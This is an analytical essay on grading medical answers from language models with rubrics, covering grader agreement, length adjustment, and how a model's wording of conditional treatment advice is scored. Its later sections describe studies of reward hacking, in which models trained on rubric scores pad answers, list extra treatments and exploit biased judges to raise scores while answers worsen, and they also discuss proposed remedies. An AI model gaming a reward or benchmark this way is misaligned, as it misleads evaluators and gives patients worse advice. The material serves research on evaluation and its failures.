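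The condition depends on why the advice is uncertain. If the user has left something out, a useful hedge identifies the missing fact and explains how it would change the advice. The headache answer says that there is too little information, but the part that Ravichandran and colleagues reprint doesn't say which details would matter, such as whether the pain began suddenly. If the medical evidence doesn't settle the question, there may be no condition to name, and the model can instead state what is unknown and what a sensible person might do in the meantime. For many conditional recommendations, the condition is the patient's preference between two outcomes.

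Telling a patient "It depends on how you feel about the side effects" is useful if she hasn't considered them, but evasive if she has just said that she would accept them. A judge therefore has to read a hedge in the context of the conversation to decide whether it is appropriate, and can't just look for particular words.

A model can pass the test by naming a condition that sounds sensible but is wrong, and the judge may lack the medical knowledge to notice. Guidelines sometimes fail the test too, since a panel may write "consider drug D" without explaining when. An answer that repeats those words is calibrated but not very helpful, and physicians could reasonably disagree about whether it deserves the points.

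HealthBench's criterion "Use appropriate hedging" doesn't apply this test, so it could give 5 points to a stock warning. *NPCBench*'s rule against vague answers is better targeted, but its judge still has to decide for itself how to tell a vague answer from one that states uncertainty appropriately.

Researchers running the missing experiment on HealthBench should compare a firm answer, one that hedges about drug D and names the condition, and one that hedges without naming any condition. Comparing only the first two would show whether hedging loses points, but not whether it should. If the judge passed the useful hedge and failed the evasive one, its strictness would be justified. If it failed both, the scoring would be penalising the answer closest to the panel's advice.

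## Why benchmark designers prefer yes-or-no criteria

Designers who choose yes-or-no criteria mainly want consistency, so that two graders who read the same answer reach the same verdict. If graders disagree, a difference between two models' scores may come from the graders. Evaluations of health answers have also often used scales with several grades, which might seem to suit conditional recommendations better because such advice lies between yes and no.

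### Precise questions in place of broad ratings

Google's researchers tested this reasoning on metabolic health, which covers diabetes, cardiovascular disease and obesity. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how the team started with a conventional rubric that used Likert scales, on which a grader rates a broad quality from, say, 1 to 5. The team rewrote the broad items as a larger set of narrow yes-or-no questions. Graders agreed with one another significantly more on these questions than on the Likert scales.

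The rewriting made the rubric too long for people to complete at reasonable cost, so the team used Gemini, Google's language model, to filter out irrelevant criteria. Gemini received the user's question, the answer and one criterion at a time, and classified the criterion as relevant or irrelevant. Its classifications matched the majority view of three medical experts 77% of the time. Even with those errors, the shortened rubric kept the higher agreement. Filtering also cut grading time by more than half, which made the rubric faster to complete than the Likert version. The time saving therefore came from asking fewer questions, and the yes-or-no format alone would have made grading slower.

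The yes-or-no scores also responded better to a known drop in quality. The team took the health records of 141 people with metabolic conditions and had a model answer questions about them twice, once with the full data and once without the key measurements. An automated grader using yes-or-no criteria consistently scored the second set of answers lower. With Likert scales, the difference was smaller and less consistent.

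This is good evidence for asking narrow questions but weaker evidence for using only two grades, because the team changed both at once. Narrow questions with three grades might have worked just as well. The sensitivity test also suited yes-or-no criteria, because an answer written without the patient's measurements lacks content that a criterion can check for. That kind of check doesn't catch overstated advice, where no such content is missing. Metwally and McDuff acknowledge that the finer ratings of a Likert scale are useful in some situations.

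Outside medicine, *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with criteria worth −10 to 10 points, as in HealthBench. Its written rules required experts to make each criterion true or false and objective enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. Each criterion also had to test only one thing and contain all the information a grader needs.

Even under these rules, experts agreed only moderately. On 101 tasks, two experts who marked the same answers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.605.

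For conditional advice, the rule that criteria include all the necessary information would push physicians to write explicit ones, such as "presents drug D as optional", which would help the judge. But the rule that most readers must agree could lead a designer to drop criteria about how firmly advice is stated. The clinicians in the study by Farrow and colleagues, for instance, often disagreed about whether overconfidence mattered. A rubric without criteria for firmness would look more reliable, but it couldn't detect overstatement.

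### Two grades against three

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct numbers in favour of two grades. The benchmark has 101 research tasks, from consumer questions to technical documentation. Three "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports, produced 303 answers. Nine experts and three language models marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For the two-grade results, Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

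They measured agreement between judges and experts with macro F1. For each grade, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that grade that match the expert's. Recall is the share of the expert's uses that the judge matched. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 values for all the grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. The table gives the range for each judge across the three systems.

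| Judge | Two grades | Three grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.717–0.732 | 0.538–0.553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.718–0.742 | 0.527–0.532 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.721–0.760 | 0.557–0.567 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell answers apart. The three systems ranked the same with two grades as with three, which supports this conclusion. Counting partial verdicts as failures lowered each system's score by 0.06 to 0.08.

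However, chance alone would produce much of the gap in agreement. A judge that ignored the answers and guessed, using each grade as often as the experts do, would have a macro F1 of about 1/2 with two grades and 1/3 with three, a drop of 0.17. The real judges' average fell by 0.19, from 0.73 to 0.55. With two grades, they covered about 46% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, compared with 32% with three. Three grades therefore do look harder, but the raw figures exaggerate the difference.

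Merging the grades also removes some disagreements automatically. If the expert chose "partially satisfied" and the judge chose "not satisfied", they disagree on the three-grade scale but agree on the two-grade one. Because nobody marked the answers again with only two options, the study can't show that people or models are more consistent when answering yes-or-no questions, or that the middle grade carries no information.

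For conditional advice, the middle grade, "partially satisfied", may be the most informative. Under the criterion "recommends drug D", an answer that calls D an option would probably get that grade. Once "partially satisfied" is merged with "not satisfied", the answer scores the same as one that never mentions D.

Clear criteria may matter as much as the number of grades. Agreement on two-grade scoring rose by 0.01 to 0.03 when Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria. It fell by about 0.20 when they had a language model expand and rephrase the criteria, which is roughly the difference in agreement between two-grade and three-grade scoring.

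### How judges do on graded scales

Other research has found close agreement on finer scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six general benchmarks, using scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when raters give the same item nearly the same score and the items differ clearly from one another. The correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

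These figures show that a graded scale can be reliable, but Li and colleagues didn't test yes-or-no scoring, so the figures don't show that a graded scale is better. They also don't show that fewer grades work better, because raters could use fractions on every scale. Averaging also hides a lot of individual disagreement. HealthBench uses one judge, and single models in this study agreed with the human average less well than the combined models did, from 0.596 to 0.816 on the 0–5 scale. Agreement was lower still on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that is more like HealthBench than the other five benchmarks are. The combined models reached only 0.517 there on the 0–5 scale and did slightly better on 0–10.

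A test that used both formats suggests that graded scales can look worse than they are when only exact matches count. In *Autorubric*, which presents a software framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash mark 100 chatbot conversations. The model matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On four criteria with ordered grades, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one grade 85% to 93% of the time. A miss by one grade on a four-grade scale changes the score by a third of the criterion's value, while any miss on a yes-or-no criterion changes it by the full value.

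The comparison is only suggestive, because factual accuracy may be easier to judge than helpfulness, and a language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend yes-or-no criteria where there is a defensible threshold and ordered grades where differences of degree are meaningful. The strength of advice seems to suit ordered grades, although "presents drug D as optional" also sets a fairly clear threshold.

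Yes-or-no criteria don't guarantee agreement. *Autorubric* reports how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the same research reports on 931 yes-or-no criteria. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.532 for core findings, 0.566 for supporting points and 0.477 for details classed as "nice to have". These figures don't show how well either model would match an expert. Because "nice to have" describes importance rather than strength, the result suggests that judges are less consistent about minor content, but not that they have particular trouble with conditional advice.

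Yes-or-no criteria can be unreliable for matters of degree. *Autorubric* reports a run on university chemistry answers in which the rubric had one criterion for fully explaining a relationship and another for partially explaining it. The judge agreed with the human grader on the "partially" criterion for only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit where the grader had not. A likely reason is that a full explanation also contains a partial one, while the grader reserved "partially" for answers that fell short. A judge given one criterion at a time has no indication that "partially" excludes full explanations. A rubric with separate criteria for "suggests drug D" and "recommends drug D" could easily have the same problem.

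In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the same researchers tested newer judges on a wider range of tasks (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). They used two sets of yes-or-no verdicts and seven sets that mostly had ordered grades. One of the yes-or-no sets contained 406 verdicts from HealthBench, excluding cases where physicians tied. Three fast, cheap language models matched the physicians on 70% to 80% of these verdicts, with kappas from 0.42 to 0.59.

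Results on the ordered grades varied much more. The three models matched the human grade 14% to 72% of the time and did worst on essays by people learning English. In all seven sets, the models agreed more with one another than with the human grades. In six, all three gave lower grades on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human graders may have followed conventions missing from the written grade descriptions. Any scale of firmness would carry this risk, since graders would need to agree on where "slightly too firm" begins.

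A strict judge can cause the same trouble with yes-or-no criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three models, marked 40% of the HealthBench criteria as met, while the physicians marked 54%. The yes-or-no and graded sets also covered different tasks, and no set had the same criteria in both formats, so the different results don't show which format is more reliable.

### Where HealthBench's physicians disagree

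Medical uncertainty might seem a stronger objection to yes-or-no criteria, because doctors who don't know the right answer might be unable to agree on whether a model's reply deserves the points. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians, who had marked models' replies against the benchmark's 34 consensus criteria. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one reply. At least two physicians marked each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

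Chance could explain much of the agreement on the other 77.5%. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two who guessed at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. That implies a kappa of roughly 0.37, well below the 0.589 for PRBench's experts in law and finance. Disagreement among physicians also limits how closely a model judge can match them. GPT-4.1 matches their judgments with a macro F1 of 0.709, about as well as the physicians agree with one another.

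Borgohain and Mariathas then looked at where the variation in the verdicts came from. Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for 2.4% of it. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the individual case or on chance. This last figure includes both disagreement and real differences between answers that met a criterion and answers that didn't. The rate of split verdicts implies that disagreement within cases makes up roughly 60% of all the variation. That is far more than individual strictness explains, so removing the strictest and most lenient physicians would hardly reduce the disagreement.

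Rewording the criteria might not help much either. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria as factual, procedural or evaluative. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with evaluative wording, but wording and length together explained only about 1.2% of the disagreement. This estimate is rough because there were so few criteria and the models agreed only moderately about which were evaluative. Still, it gives little support to the idea that objective wording is enough to make physicians agree.

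The type of uncertainty in the conversation made a larger difference. HealthBench's labels for reducible and irreducible uncertainty covered 8,526 of the cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | reference group |
| Only uncertainty that medicine can't resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some that more information could resolve | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

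The odds of a split are the number of split cases divided by the number of unanimous ones, and the odds ratio compares each group's odds with the first group's. Missing information more than doubled the odds. Real medical uncertainty barely changed them, but the 95% interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

Physicians can agree on yes-or-no verdicts even where the medicine is uncertain, because they are judging the answer and not directly the treatment. If nobody knows whether drug D is safe to take for ten years, two physicians may have different hunches but still agree that an answer tells the patient the question is open. Conversations in the theme on responding under uncertainty had the lowest disagreement rate of the seven themes, at 19.2%.

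The result's implications for conditional recommendations are less clear. If a patient's unstated preferences count as missing information, many of these conversations belong in the third group, where physicians disagreed about twice as often. Physicians also tended to disagree on answers of middling quality, though this is partly because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality from the same verdicts. An answer that offers drug D with conditions is a natural borderline case under the criterion "recommends drug D".

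Because the consensus criteria don't mention any particular drug, the analysis can't show how physicians would mark "presents drug D as optional". Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every split was one against one, with no majority to show which verdict was more common. No physician marked the same case twice, so some of the splits may have arisen because a physician's verdict on the same case can vary from day to day. The comparison of uncertainty types doesn't appear to adjust for the criterion, so some of the gap could arise because different criteria apply to different conversations.

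### When graders agree but miss the error

Agreement among graders shows that a criterion is reliable, but the criterion may still not measure what matters. For example, every physician and judge might agree that "start drug D" meets the criterion "mentions drug D as an option", even though the advice is too firm. Designers who choose criteria by grader agreement might even prefer this one to a criterion about firmness.

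Agreement among language models is weaker evidence still, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a cheaper kind of judge that returns probabilities instead of written explanations. On Jev's most confident errors on the ordered grades, the three language models had given the same wrong grade 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. If a benchmark team uses a second model to check its judge, the two could therefore agree closely on answers that both graded incorrectly.

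Graders seem able to give reliable yes-or-no verdicts on firmness when they know how strong the recommendation is, since the endoscopy experts who marked GPT-5's wording for Maida and colleagues agreed closely.

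## How point totals and training on them favour saying more

The way HealthBench adds up verdicts favours longer answers. Because the total ignores length, the safest way to score well is to name every plausible treatment, including those a panel only suggested, in case the physician put them in the rubric.

### Why naming more options pays

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that presence checks carry 76.1% of HealthBench's points, which is different from their share of its criteria. Checks for specific statements carry 31.6% of the points, checks for safety advice such as "see a professional" 18.6%, and checks for lists of items 12.6%. Criteria for which the judge must verify that the content is correct carry only 7.8%.

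Suppose a guideline recommends one treatment and says doctors may consider three others. A physician could reasonably award points for any of the four. An answer that names all four earns whatever points are available, and it loses none for the extra names unless a criterion penalises them. Naming an option doesn't overstate it, and many patients would want to hear about all four. But a bare list doesn't show which treatment the guideline recommends and which three it merely allows.

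*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a direct test of this incentive on 300 clinical cases. The researchers edited a model's answers and recorded how a reward based on summed criteria changed. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about 1 point, so the effects of the added test and the deletion are no larger than noise. Language models wrote the rubrics in this experiment, and HealthBench's physicians might have penalised the unnecessary test more often.

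Developers who study their models' lost points find the same incentive. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe adapting a general model, Kimi-K2.6, for healthcare. Its failures on HealthBench came mostly from omitting required points, and much less from penalties. They trained it on synthetic examples aimed at those omissions, and its score on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, rose from 0.503 to 0.601. They rejected that model because it did much worse on a subset of the conversations. After they removed template text from the examples and shortened the training, the score reached 0.634, and the final model scored 0.662. Many of the omissions were probably real faults, so the gain may well reflect better answers. But a developer who trains a model to recover lost points will mostly be teaching it to include more.

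Physicians' own scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that physicians who wrote replies to HealthBench conversations without AI help scored about 0.13. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, scored 0.21 on a sample of 1,000 conversations in the reward-hacking study. The physicians and the model may not have answered the same conversations, but it would be surprising if that model gave better medical advice than doctors.

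One explanation is that physicians write briefly and leave out things a rubric counts. Another is that they don't normally write long replies to strangers' messages, so they may do it badly or without much effort. Models may also give patients more of the information they need. All three explanations could be true, and the score alone can't show how much each one matters. A blind comparison by other clinicians, with answers matched for length, would help separate them. Until then, the score of 0.13 is poor evidence about physicians' judgment, and it doesn't show whether they word conditional advice well.

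### What the length adjustment corrects

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 with a correction for length. If *s* is an answer's raw score and *L* its length in characters, the adjusted score is:

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,(L - 2000), \qquad c = 0.0000294$$

An answer of exactly 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, while longer answers score slightly lower and shorter ones slightly higher. An extra 2,000 characters, roughly a page of text, lowers the score by about 0.06.

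The length adjustment is enough to discourage padding that earns no points, but it hardly affects the choice between firm and hedged advice. A 150-character sentence explaining that a patient could reasonably decline drug D lowers the score by about 0.004. The expected gain from firm wording in the earlier example, about 0.12, is nearly 30 times as large. In the earlier rubric, the criterion about D was worth 7 of 20 points, or 0.35, and an answer would need almost 12,000 extra characters to lose that much. The adjustment even favours the firm answer very slightly, since "start drug D" is shorter than the same advice with its conditions.

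The adjustment also does little to stop an answer from listing optional treatments. Naming one more treatment in 200 characters lowers the score by about 0.006. If a typical criterion is worth 5 of a rubric's 50 points, meeting it adds 0.10, so naming the treatment raises the expected score whenever the chance that the rubric rewards it is above about 6%. A guideline's "consider" recommendations would often exceed that threshold. A larger *c* would raise the threshold, but it would also increase the penalty for every useful qualification.

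*InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that compares medical benchmarks, reports recent length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional. Its researchers ran each of 22 models eight times on every task, adjusted each answer's score for length before averaging, and clipped only the final mean. They left the original HealthBench out of their index because it no longer separated the models well enough. The table shows adjusted scores out of 100 for the five models that rank highest on the project's overall index.

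| Model | Treatment planning | Assessment and diagnosis | Patient communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.8 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.5 | 60.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3 | 67.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.1 | 64.4 | 78.5 |

All five models did worse on treatment planning than on assessment and diagnosis. Conditional recommendations are probably common in treatment planning, but the scores can't show whether the models lost points for being too firm, too cautious or incomplete. The reported scores are reduced by 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters by which a model's average answer exceeds 2,000, so a reader can't recover the raw scores without the average lengths.

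### How training magnifies small differences

Most recent studies that train models on rubric scores use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16, and the judge's verdicts on each answer determine its reward *r*. Training then makes an answer more likely or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

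Because of the division, small differences in score can have a large effect. If eight answers differ only on the criterion about drug D and six meet it, those six each have an advantage of 0.58 and the other two each have −1.73. These numbers are the same whether the criterion is worth 7 points or 1, because its weight cancels out. With the pass rates assumed earlier, 95% for firm answers and 60% for hedged ones, the average advantage in a large group split evenly between the two would be about 0.42 for firm answers and −0.42 for hedged ones. Real answers also differ on other criteria, which weakens the effect but doesn't, on average, change its direction.

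Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed this amplification by deliberately building a bias into the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HealthBench and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as self-praise. When a model learned to exploit a bonus, its reward kept rising while its score from the ordinary judge, which excluded the bonus, levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a bonus, but fell to 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

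In the HealthBench runs, models began exploiting the bias towards one feature at around step 68 and towards another at around step 460. Exploitation generally began earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers. Firm wording may be common in good answers, because they should state strong recommendations firmly. If so, models could learn firmness as a general habit during training and apply it to conditional advice too. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test firm wording, and their bonus was far larger than any plausible gain from it. Models also never learned to exploit one of the four biases on HealthBench, which favoured a particular format.

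### Higher scores and worse answers

The reward-hacking study looked for the same problem without adding a bias. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. The weaker GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in one run, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judged them in another. Three frontier models that took no part in the training then checked the verdicts.

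Many of the gains with the weaker judge were false. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met. The share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

In 16.6% of the false credits across the study's medical and science runs, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. A judge that makes this mistake could pass "start drug D" under the criterion "presents drug D as optional and says what the choice depends on". Even the most careful of the three wordings discussed earlier would then not prevent overstatement.

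Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After the medical run with that judge, frontier models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Frontier models comparing the answers without a rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, and the table shows how the average ratings changed with training.

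| Quality, rated without a rubric | Study's own medical prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The decline was much smaller on HealthBench, where penalties account for more of the points. The judges that worked without a rubric were also language models, prompted to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark down padding. Clinicians might have valued the extra content more. But the two kinds of grading moved in opposite directions, so a rising rubric score is weak evidence that the answers got better overall.

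In the HealthBench results, the average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters during training, and the score rose from 0.212 to 0.308. Applying HealthBench Professional's length adjustment to these averages reduces the gain from 0.096 to about 0.056. The trained model would still score clearly higher, although the judges without a rubric rated it slightly worse.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a larger split between coverage, the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, and appropriateness, the score on its consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. After they trained Qwen3-4B on a summed medical reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires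 that the referral not be buried in text.

The researchers trained another version with half the maximum answer length, in case excess length was the cause. Its answers were 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. The length cap reduced the amount of text without changing which content the reward favoured. HealthBench Professional's adjustment has the same limitation.

None of these studies reports how firmly the trained models recommended treatments. The reward-hacking study mentions overconfidence as a fault that is hard to list in a rubric, but its judges didn't rate answers for it. Some consensus criteria concern hedging, but the appropriateness score combines them with criteria on other subjects. The claim that training on rubrics makes models overstate conditional advice is therefore an inference.

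Training could also push in the other direction. In the reward-hacking study, the model went from meeting 45% of HealthBench's safety-advice criteria to meeting 56%, one of the largest gains for any type of criterion. A trained model might warn patients more often to see a doctor while also telling them to start drug D, and a single measure of "hedging" would not show this conflict.

This question needs a separate study, which could repeat Maida and colleagues' test on one model before and after rubric training, without telling the clinicians which version wrote each answer. The 15 weak recommendations in the original test would be far too few. Detecting a fall in well-worded answers from 60% to 45% would take roughly 170, or somewhat fewer if the analysis pairs the two answers to each question.

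### Proposed remedies and their effect on hedging

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points for each criterion separately, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision by including many easy items. In its proposed remedy, ProRubric, a language model sorts a rubric's criteria once, before training, into two to five groups that follow the stages of care, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what to do next. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the points if the answer does something like delay urgent care.

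| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up separate verdicts causes part of the harm. ProRubric did slightly better but remained well below the original model, and its answers were still long, at about 9,800 characters compared with 3,000 for the original. Asking the judge for one score for the whole list worked about as well, so the strict all-or-nothing rule may not be essential.

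Grouping makes each criterion's wording matter more for conditional advice. If "recommends drug D" (7 points) shares a group with "explains the side effects" (5 points), a hedged answer that fails the first criterion loses all 12 points. On a 20-point rubric, that lowers the score by 0.60 instead of 0.35. But if the group contains "says that declining is reasonable", an answer that insists on D loses the whole group, however many of the group's other criteria it meets. A failure clause could also cover overstatement directly, for instance "presents an optional treatment as the only choice". The published examples concern other failures, so nobody knows how well a judge would apply such a clause.

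Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a measure of what an answer should have left out. They treat the usual rubric score as recall, *R*, the share of the desired content that the answer covers. Precision, *P*, is the share of its sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Their reward, FORK, combines the two, and in its simplest form it is:

$$r = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

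A language model matches sentences to the criteria they address. Sentences that address the same criterion split one unit of credit equally, so repetition earns little. Sentences whose credit falls below a chosen threshold count as unnecessary.

Ryu and colleagues trained the small model from the reward-hacking study on the same medical data. With the standard reward, its answers grew from about 2,400 to 9,200 characters and beat the original model's in 3.1% of comparisons judged without a rubric. With FORK, its answers averaged about 3,500 characters and won 68.0% of comparisons. Recall was only slightly lower with FORK, at 32.5% compared with 35.7% for the standard reward. On HealthBench, the win rate was 74.1% with FORK and 7.1% with the standard reward.

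FORK could still discourage useful hedging. An answer with ten sentences, eight of them necessary and correct, and a recall of 0.80 earns a reward of 0.80. If it gains a sentence saying that the patient could reasonably decline drug D, and no criterion asks for this, the grader may count the sentence as unnecessary. Precision then falls to 8/11 and the reward to 0.76. This loss of 0.04 is about nine times what HealthBench Professional's length adjustment would deduct for the same sentence. A model could avoid the loss by putting the condition in the same sentence as the recommendation, which might also improve the writing. A criterion that asks for the condition is a more reliable solution.

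Ryu and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy. They added two general criteria to every rubric, one of which requires all claims to be correct and supported, with nothing "overconfident". The trained model still won only 4.3% of comparisons with the original. They didn't measure overconfidence separately, so the result is little evidence about it, but the general warning clearly did not outweigh the many points available for content.

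A third remedy deals with judges that give credit for content an answer doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. In one example, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit.

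Fan and Yoon found that judges also gave undeserved credit for empty reassurance, general safety advice and defensive qualifications. Training could therefore reward evasive hedges. Under the criterion "says what the choice depends on", a judge might accept "this depends on your individual situation", and the model would then score no higher on that criterion for naming the side effects the patient needs to weigh.

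Fan and Yoon's remedy has the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. Between stages of training, the method also rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to the types of criteria the model often fails. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hard subset, it beat ordinary rubric training by 2.5 to 3.2 points across three small models. Removing only the evidence checks lowered one model's score by 1.2 points, so the checks explain only part of the gain. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once.

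Fan and Yoon's rubric for PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, comes closest to addressing overstatement. It penalises answers that contradict or overstate the abstract. In an example of how the weights adapt, the penalty grows from −6 to −8 points because the model often makes this error, and the revised wording names the specific claims that the abstract doesn't support. For PubMedQA, Fan and Yoon report how often the final yes, no or maybe was correct, which rose from 72.4% with ordinary rubric training to 78.4% for one model, but not whether the explanations overstated the evidence less often.

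## Ways to write the strength of a recommendation into a rubric

A single yes-or-no criterion can't separately rank an answer that recommends a drug firmly, one that recommends it conditionally and one that leaves it out. Physicians can keep yes-or-no marking and still separate the three by writing a second criterion or a penalty. Other benchmarks use graded scales, minimum scores or weights tied to evidence, but most of these don't measure how firmly an answer gives advice.

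### Splitting the criterion or adding a penalty

In the earlier example, drug D accounted for 7 of a rubric's 20 positive points. A physician could split these into 4 points for naming D and 3 for presenting it as optional. Or the physician could keep all 7 points for naming D and deduct 4 if the answer presents it as required. All three answers still earn the other 13 points. The scores below are for a judge that makes no mistakes.

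| Design | A: "start D" | B: D as an option, with conditions | C: D left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points for naming D, 3 for presenting it as optional | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 7 points for naming D, minus 4 for presenting it as required | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Both designs put B first and C last, and the judge still returns only true or false for each criterion.

A split can never put A below C, because A always earns the points for naming D. This works if D is cheap and mild. If D is toxic and helps only slightly, telling every patient to start it may do more harm than leaving it out, and a penalty can reflect this. Deducting 2 points leaves A at 0.90, deducting 7 brings it level with C at 0.65, and deducting 10 lowers it to 0.50. The penalty should therefore depend on the harm to patients who take D because of the advice but would have refused it had they known they had a choice.

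Large penalties can train a model to leave out D, so patients never hear about a treatment that most informed people would choose. With a 10-point penalty, a model that hasn't learned to word conditional advice scores higher by never mentioning D than by recommending it too firmly. With a 4-point penalty, recommending D too firmly still scores higher than leaving it out, and the model can raise its score further by adding the conditions.

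A penalty is also easier to add to an existing rubric. In Shi and colleagues' formula, deductions don't change the denominator, so a new penalty has no effect on answers that avoid it. If a physician instead kept the original 7 points and added a 3-point criterion for presenting D as optional, the positive total would rise to 23 and C's score would fall from 0.65 to 0.57, although nobody had decided that leaving out D was a worse mistake.

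Judges will sometimes misapply the penalty. If the judge applies it to 80% of firm answers and 5% of conditional ones, as assumed earlier, A would average 0.84 and B 0.99. B still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15.

Rubrics also need penalties for understating strong recommendations. If they deducted points only for overstatement, a model could learn to call everything optional, including folate in pregnancy. A rubric for a conversation about folate in pregnancy could deduct 4 points from an answer that presents it as a personal preference. Rubric writers can produce many penalties. Dixit and Hosseini report that penalties make up 39% of the 5,262 criteria in MentalHealthBench, a mental health benchmark in eleven languages.

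Neither design penalizes vague answers. "Drug D may suit some people, so ask your doctor" names D and presents it as optional, so it scores 1.00 under both. An answer that calls D optional and then advises against it also scores 1.00. A rubric needs further criteria to catch these answers.

### Graded scales

A graded scale could combine the two criteria into one, with 7 points for presenting D as an option, 4 for recommending it too firmly and none for leaving it out. This would give the same scores as the split, as a three-grade scale always does when only answers that meet the first yes-or-no criterion can meet the second. With the scale, though, the judge sees all the grades together, so it is less likely to confuse a partial answer with a full one. But a middle grade that means "partly right" would cover both answers that are too weak and answers that are too firm. A scale for firmness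 needs its best grade in the middle, with "too weak" on one side and "too firm" on the other.

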